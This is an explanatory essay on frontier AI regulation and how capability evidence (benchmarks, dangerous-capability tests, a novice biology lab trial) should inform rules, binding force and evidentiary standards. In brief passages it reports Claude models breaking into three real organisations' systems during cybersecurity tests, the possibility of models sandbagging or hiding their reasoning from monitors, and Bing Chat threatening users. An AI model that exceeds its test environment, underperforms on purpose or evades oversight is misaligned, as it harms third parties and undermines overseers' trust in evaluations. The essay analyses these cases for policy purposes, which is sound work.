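# How Evidence About AI Capabilities Should Shape Regulation: Principles, Rules and Legal Force

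## The choices regulators face

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and company commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have worked on it since 2023. Their main concern is severe harm from chemical or biological weapons made with AI help, attacks on critical software, and models that evade human control. Legislators find these requirements hard to write because, by the time a law takes effect, the models it covers may be able to do things that no model could do when the legislature voted.

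New York's legislature, for example, passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, according to *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December and signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, about eighteen months after the legislature passed it.

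AI models changed a great deal in those months. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, tracks their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it predicts a model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025. In May 2026, almost eight months before the law was due to take effect, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

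How fast time horizons are growing depends on which years one counts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. A commentary on the same update, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, argued that the more recent trend was roughly tenfold a year. Over eighteen months, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about six and the faster one by about thirty. Both rates are uncertain, since METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and most of the tasks involve software. But people who follow the field closely have also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours by February of that year.

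### Basic terms

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model leaves the category once enough newer ones have passed it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager) instead defines the term by danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety. This category mostly grows, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after a stronger one appears. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question in 2023, thought the first definition more feasible for regulation because it directs attention to the models governments understand least. However, a law that uses it can stop covering an older model that still poses a risk.

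*Capability evidence* is any observation that bears on what an AI model can do. Some comes from *capability evaluations*, structured tests of whether a model can perform a given task, often a dangerous one. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Reports of real incidents count as capability evidence too. None of this evidence is final, even for a model already on sale. Anderljung and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly drawn new abilities out of existing models through further training, better prompts or access to software tools.

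A *rule* states in advance the specific conduct that the law requires or forbids. A *principle* states a goal and leaves the regulated company to decide how to meet it. Schuett and colleagues give the example of driving, where a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. For AI, a rule could require developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, while a principle could state only that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".

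With a rule such as a speed limit, the legislature decides beforehand what is required, so drivers know exactly what they must do and a camera can check whether they comply. A principle such as "reasonable speed" requires drivers to judge what is reasonable in fog or heavy traffic, and an official decides afterwards whether they got it right. Most real requirements fall between the two. For example, a duty to test before release is fairly specific about timing but leaves open which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. A regulator could make the duty more specific by naming a test protocol.

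A more specific rule is not necessarily stricter. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) observes that an instruction to "drive slowly" would slow traffic more than a posted limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten below their usual speed.

### How specific, and how binding

A *binding requirement* is a principle or rule that the law can enforce with penalties or orders. Whether a requirement is binding is a separate choice from how specific it is, though debates about AI often assume that principles are inherently non-binding and rules are binding. In their study of international agreements, Abbott and colleagues distinguish precision (how clearly a text defines the required conduct) from obligation (whether the text legally binds anyone), and hold that each can vary independently. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust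 statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" in very general words, and courts enforce it. The Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise, but the states that signed it explicitly said it was not legally binding.

AI policy now includes binding principles, binding rules, voluntary principles and voluntary rules. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets a binding principle by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". New York's RAISE Act sets a binding rule that developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them, according to CIO Dive. Both voluntary examples come from the EU's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. In the part on severe risks,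 the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is a principle, and to report incidents within set numbers of days, which is a rule.

| | Binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle** | EU AI Act, Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks | European Commission code of practice, Measure 8.3: promote a healthy risk culture |
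| **Rule** | New York's RAISE Act, in CIO Dive's account: report safety incidents within 72 hours (from January 1, 2027) | European Commission code of practice, Measure 9.3: report serious incidents within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

Incident reporting illustrates the separation, because the Act and the code cover it at different levels of detail and with different legal force. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and leaves them to work out what that means. The voluntary code sets deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A company that ignores the code breaks no law, but it must still satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means that it meets the duty in the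 Act.

Binding rules also differ in how enforceable they are. Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, so for twelve months companies had a legal duty that no regulator could penalise them for neglecting. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

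The distinction between detailed rules and binding ones matters most when knowledge is poor. A government that does not know which safety measures work has a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but its requirements need not be voluntary. It can oblige companies to reach a goal and leave the method open. Abbott and colleagues call general rules with strong interpreters "a common and effective institutional response to uncertainty". This approach depends on the interpreters. Courts spent decades giving the Sherman Act a definite meaning. Where no court or agency can interpret an obligation, the parties under it interpret it for themselves, usually in their own favour. A binding principle for AI developers would have the same weakness if the regulator could not judge whether their methods satisfied it.

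### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Writers on technology policy use the term *pacing problem* for the gap that opens when technology changes faster than law. The RAISE Act's eighteen months are one example, and the EU's AI Act provides another. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the number of arithmetic operations used to train it exceeds a legal cutoff, called a compute threshold. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years, although the chapter had been drafted for 5 to 15 companies.

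The pacing problem has become an argument for particular kinds of law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, argues that lawmakers should first require developers to disclose their safety practices, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

A related difficulty concerns knowledge more than speed. Collingridge (1980) wrote in *The social control of technology* that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and can still change the technology. These two conditions usually do not hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. He called this the "dilemma of control", and it is now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma.

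The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the loss of control in the later period to a social cause. People and institutions adapt to a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct attempts to control it. Frontier AI adds a technical cause. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and no later order will recall every copy.

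*The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap but call for different remedies. If slowness were the only problem, a legislature could fix it by delegating decisions to an agency that can act in weeks. But in the early period Collingridge describes, even that agency would not yet know what to order.

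The severity of the dilemma is debatable. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, an essay on the ethics of technology, argues that it is not a dilemma at all. Collingridge himself saw some hope. He put little faith in better prediction and recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct as they learn. Frontier AI leaves some room for this because developers release models in generations. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Evidence about one model can shape the requirements for its successors if somebody collects it and has the authority to use it. Meanwhile, the businesses that depend on the models keep growing, so the period when the technology is hard to change is getting closer.

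### The decisions in order

The first choice that capability evidence informs is when to act. Anderljung and colleagues thought the next generation of models was likely enough to be dangerous to justify preliminary measures, though they conceded that nobody could give a clear probability. The right time to act can differ between requirements. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought that a registry of large models, with duties to report training and test results, was ready to be put into law, but that it was too early to require particular safety tests because experts had not agreed on which tests to run.

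A regulator that decides to act must choose how specific a requirement should be and how much legal force to give it. Schuett and colleagues favour binding principles at first, with a few rules where practice is already clear, and a shift towards rules as knowledge improves. Governments have tried other combinations. At the 2024 Seoul summit they relied on voluntary commitments from companies, while California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53.

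Regulators also have to decide which companies the requirement covers. They risk missing dangerous models if the scope is too narrow and burdening harmless ones if it is too wide. Companies need to know whether a duty applies to them before they have to comply, so a duty that begins before training cannot depend on abilities that appear only during training. This is one reason legislators have turned to compute thresholds.

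Someone must also check compliance, either beforehand, for example by licensing a model, or afterwards, through fines and lawsuits. New York has split this work, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), between a new enforcement unit under the attorney general and a separate office in the Department of Financial Services that registers developers and oversees incident reporting. The expertise needed depends on the form of the requirement. A clerk can tell whether a report arrived within 72 hours, but judging whether a company has adequately mitigated a systemic risk requires people who understand the model about as well as its developer does, and such people are scarce in government.

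The last decision is how to revise the requirement, and a legislature does best to make it while still writing the law. Toner and Fist wanted the regulator to have authority to update the definition of a frontier model regularly. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter proposed regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Amending the statute itself is slower and may not improve it. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk AI systems, judged the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had mainly gained time.

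## What tests can show about AI capabilities

Regulators want to know how likely an AI model is to contribute to a disaster, but no test measures this directly. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed, so they measure something safer, and regulators have to infer the danger from the results. Benchmarks require the largest inference, dangerous-capability evaluations and agent tasks a smaller one, and randomized trials with human users the smallest. Reports of real misuse are more direct evidence of danger than any test, but they arrive only after someone has made an attempt. For example, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes how Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

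### Benchmarks

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Anyone with the questions can run them on each new model, so benchmarks are an easy way to compare models over time. In biology, models already score far above human specialists. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Experts average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions that include images. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and its more restricted twin, Claude Fable 5.1. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

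To infer a risk to the public from a VCT score, a regulator must assume two things that the test does not measure. The first is that the questions resemble the problems that stop would-be attackers. The second is that someone without expert training could put those questions to the model, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers three questions for judging such inferences: what is the developer claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? The strength of the inference depends heavily on whether the claim concerns something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. High arithmetic scores are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence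 that it is intelligent.

The brief uses five kinds of validity to decide whether a test and a claim match. A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity if its results agree with an established standard. It has construct validity if it measures the ability in question rather than something else, such as skill at taking tests. It has external validity if its results carry over to other settings. Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on the scores, such as whether doing so puts some group at a disadvantage.

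The brief's worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues weigh a high GPQA score against three claims of increasing breadth:

- *The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.* The score mostly supports this claim, because experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests.
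- *The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields.* This needs more evidence. GPQA covers only three sciences, and its multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. Questions in medicine or engineering, and questions with open-ended answers, would help.
- *The model has general reasoning ability.* The score largely fails to support this. A developer would have to test many types of reasoning, compare the results with other established reasoning tests, and show that the ability extends to tasks outside science, such as logical puzzles.

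Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, and a different panel might give different ratings. Their argument is also about whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A model may well have general reasoning ability, but a GPQA score cannot establish it. Similarly, a high VCT score supports the claim that a model answers virology questions better than most virologists do, but it does not establish that the model would help a novice make a virus.

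### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations require less inference because they test steps that an attacker would have to take. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks in which it had to plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would pass the screening manufacturers apply to orders and still assemble into a virus. It met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

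Here the regulator must assume that the grading matches what would happen in a laboratory. Anthropic doubts that this is true of its own screening test. The automatic grader can pass a design that wouldn't produce a working virus and reject one that might, so the company plans to retire the test.

Developers also ask human experts to attempt harmful projects with the model and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saved an expert meaningful time. The chemistry experts disagreed widely. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, the rating for help no better than a textbook or simple web search. Such ratings reflect a wider range of work than an automatic score does, but they depend heavily on who does the rating. They also come mostly from people who can spot the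 model's mistakes. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model receives a goal and a set of tools and works by itself, sometimes for hours. Agent tasks measure what a model can finish without a skilled person guiding it, which matters most for cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR's time horizons come from these tasks.

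METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 to learn whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its researchers. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and described the outside findings as consistent with that view.

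Relying on such results means assuming that success on a few well-defined tasks carries over to messier work, which is risky because models' abilities are uneven. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that leading systems excel in difficult fields yet still fail at some kinds of counting, at spatial reasoning and at recovering from errors in long tasks. The test environment can also make an attack easier or harder than it would be in the real world, although the gap between the two is sometimes smaller than testers intend. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

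### A randomized trial with 153 novices

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare their performance. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a difference larger than chance would explain is due to the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models and was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests switched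 off. The other 76 people had only the internet.

The participants then worked alone in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to deliver genes. Together, these three tasks model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave goals but not methods, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome before the trial began.

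| Outcome in the trial by Hong and colleagues | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
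| Success on a typical task, estimated from all tasks pooled | n/a | n/a | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

On the main outcome, the group with AI did slightly worse, but there were only nine successes in total, so the difference means little. The confidence interval includes both AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI raising it more than two and a half times.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers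 designed this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

Even a trial this realistic requires assumptions. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all of that and then use the weapon.

A second experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but gave them problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The two studies measured different outcomes, so comparing their ratios directly would be misleading. Still, AI gave novices a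 large advantage in answering questions and at most a modest one in hands-on work.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence of inability

When a model fails a dangerous task, the simplest explanation is that it cannot do it. There are several others.

Testers may not have drawn out a model's full ability, a problem researchers call poor *elicitation*. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Better use might have led to more successes, although the people who used AI most did no better at cell culture than the rest. Zhang's results are stronger evidence of the problem. The models working alone often outscored the novices they were meant to help, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

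Refusals create a similar difficulty because a model that declines to answer gets the same low score as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed.

A failure can also go out of date, because a test of one model doesn't measure later improvements to it or more specialised models released afterwards. In the laboratory trial, AI users struggled with DNA assembly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that Biomni Lab, a specialised biology model that appeared after the trial, substantially reduces errors in sequence analysis. Citing the International AI Safety Report, Xavier adds that recent gains have come partly from further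 training after the main training run and from giving models more computation while they work on an answer.

In a 2024 exercise, the research organisation RAND had teams of researchers play attackers planning a biological attack, and found that a language model made little difference to their plans. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about this result, asking whether those teams would later have arrived at a deadlier weapon or found other harmful uses for the model.

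A more unusual possibility is that the model recognises the test and behaves more cautiously than in ordinary use, or deliberately performs below its ability (*sandbagging*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. Its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but this is weaker evidence because the company also rated the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Developers can make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes new scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that the company's alignment testing still has limits.

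A small sample weakens a negative result even in an otherwise sound trial. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, because so few novices succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### Why a passed test can overstate the risk

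The same trial shows how a model can do well on a test but add little to the danger. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, but novices often cannot. The AI group in the trial submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

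Users' impressions can mislead too. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Regulators should be careful with evaluations that rely on asking people how useful a model was.

Tests of a model's underlying ability usually leave out the safeguards on the product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the public can use only Fable 5.1, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. If the safeguards work, a score for Mythos 5.1 therefore overstates what an ordinary customer can obtain. But safeguards may not work reliably. In Zhang's experiment, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

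Even a real improvement in laboratory skill does not increase public risk by the same proportion, because an attack also requires a motive, materials and a way to use the weapon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future version of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and they associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a doubling would still be alarming.

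### The trial and the Opus 5.5 decision

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that AI did not significantly improve novices' completion of the core tasks. Seven months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company treats the model as able to help with biological and chemical weapons. A legislator who read only the headlines might think the two contradict each other.

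Anthropic's safety framework has two capability thresholds in this area. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and deploy them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

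The trial and the decision concern different models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got access to GPT-5 only after six weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 thirteen months after the trial finished, with several generations of Claude in between. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

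The trial and CB-1 also differ in scope. The trial measured whether novices completed a set of laboratory tasks more often with AI. CB-1 covers the whole path from obtaining a weapon to deploying it, including planning and logistics. Anthropic's experts found Mythos 5.1 very strong in those two areas, but a model could help greatly with them and still be of little use for growing cells.

The biggest difference is in the standard of proof. Hong and colleagues tested their data against the presumption that AI makes no difference, as is normal in science, and weak data are not enough to reject that presumption. For CB-1, Anthropic started from the opposite presumption. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the company wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed. Opus 5.5 differed only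 modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests and received the same treatment. This decision means that Anthropic is not confident enough to do without the safeguards, not that it has found that novices can now make weapons. The Mythos 5.1 card is inconsistent on this point, because its summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but its detailed results support only the view that it "may cross" the threshold.

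Anthropic was firmer in judging that the model falls short of CB-2. It cited weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, including a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, and found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. MCNAIR, which independently assessed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that this conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged its help. The wide disagreement among the chemistry experts is a reason to treat such judgements with caution. A regulator should probably examine the CB-2 decision more closely than the CB-1 decision, since a developer that wrongly finds a model below a threshold may leave out safeguards it needs. The CB-2 decision had smaller immediate consequences in this case because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards anyway.

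The evidence would really conflict only if something like a repeat of the trial, with Opus 5.5, skilled users and enough participants, produced a narrow interval around no effect. Whether governments should wait for such evidence is a separate question.

### What to ask of a reported result

Salaudeen and colleagues propose that developers be required to state which claims their evaluations support, and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims, before anyone deploys AI in critical areas such as healthcare. A regulator could ask the same of frontier developers, and would need five further details to judge their answers.

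A report of test results should identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active, because one product name can cover several versions. Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5.1 came from more than one version, some with refusal training and some without. A model can also change after release. Maier argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026) that a company can alter the quality of a model it hosts without customers being able to tell. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which follows how models respond to 542 biology prompts, found that most models stayed steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

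**Elicitation effort.** The regulator should know how long the testers had, which tools and prompts they used, and how they dealt with refusals. Small technical choices can affect scores. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT to support newer models' settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and a regulator should be reluctant to base a decision on a gap that small.

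**Comparison group.** A test shows what AI adds only if someone also attempts the same task without it. In one of Anthropic's exercises, five teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the work of general biologists from that of plant disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the general biologists lacked. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it contributed. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but opinions of this kind shifted considerably during the laboratory trial.

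A developer that reports "no significant effect" should also report the range of effects consistent with its data and the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected. When the evidence consists of expert ratings, the regulator needs to see the individual ratings, because an average can hide disagreement like that among Anthropic's chemists.

The relevant date for a test result is when the testing took place. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator who reads the paper today learns how much the models of mid-2025 helped people with four hours of training in using them.

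## How strong the evidence must be before governments act

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 suggested a modest benefit from AI but could not rule out that there was none. A government that requires proof of danger before it regulates would not act on this result, but one that requires proof of safety would. Neither requirement is obviously right. How much proof to require depends on the consequences of regulating a harmless model and of leaving a dangerous one unregulated.

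*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it traces the dilemma to two causes. Scientists cannot yet predict or explain much of what models do, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Only research can close the scientific gaps, but governments can order developers to disclose what they know.

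### Calls for evidence-based policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors, argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It also calls for research on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. The laboratory trial measured something close to this, because its comparison group had internet access.

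Bommasani's group has since put as much weight on how policy can speed up the production of evidence as on how evidence should shape policy. In 2025 it recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a model's safeguards to study them and risk a ban or a lawsuit for doing so. The group did not say how much evidence should justify each action.

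### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), draws a stricter conclusion. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that governments should keep to existing law until they understand the marginal risks of AI. He points out that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models have been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also found no meaningful example of a deepfake, a realistic AI-made fake, swaying the 2024 US presidential election.

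A government that acts on such alarms may aim at the wrong risk. Casado gives the example of repeated attempts to require "backdoors" in phones and encryption so that the authorities can read messages. He writes that these attempts failed and that such requirements might even weaken security. He adds that a rule could delay benefits such as cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors.

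Compliance costs can also protect the largest companies. A big developer can spread the cost of lawyers and reports over billions of dollars of revenue, but a startup cannot. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their advantage and shut out competitors. Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026) add that uncertainty about future rules is already discouraging open-source releases and pushing new developers towards Chinese open models. One source of uncertainty is the number of proposals. Dawn Song, one of Bommasani's co-authors, counted 120 federal proposals on AI in a single year and another 600 in the states, according to Fortune (2024).

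While governments wait for stronger evidence, existing law still covers AI. As a16z notes, criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law apply to anyone who uses AI to break them. But these laws mostly operate after someone has caused harm, when a lawsuit would do little to remedy something like an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues also describe how hard it can be to trace an AI-related harm to a particular design choice or company.

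Casado told Fortune that as a venture capitalist he clearly has a bias, which is a reason to check his arguments but does not refute them. The GPT-2 example shows that one alarm was premature, but it is weak evidence about current models. The evidence has also changed since he wrote. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Casado also does not estimate the cost of compliance.

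Casado defines marginal risk much more narrowly than the academics he cites. For him, it means a new *class* of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that doubled the number of people able to make a known virus would add a great deal of risk by the academics' definition, but it might add none by Casado's, since people could already make viruses.

### The case against a high bar

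Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that six biases skew the existing evidence on AI. They conclude that a government that acts only on strong evidence will systematically neglect some risks.

Companies disclose selectively. In 2023, Microsoft's web assistant Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but it may still associate that group with less flattering words. And people who rely on past experience will miss unprecedented failures. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly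 because of that record.

The other biases come from the researchers. Most are from a few countries, and they may overlook problems such as caste discrimination in India. Their field also values performance highly. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found far more emphasis on how well systems worked than on users' rights or ethical principles. Finally, much of the money comes from industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

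But some biases could exaggerate the danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that professional forecasters overlap heavily with communities worried about human extinction. The biases Casper and colleagues describe are therefore a good reason to collect better evidence, but not to assume that the missing evidence would be alarming.

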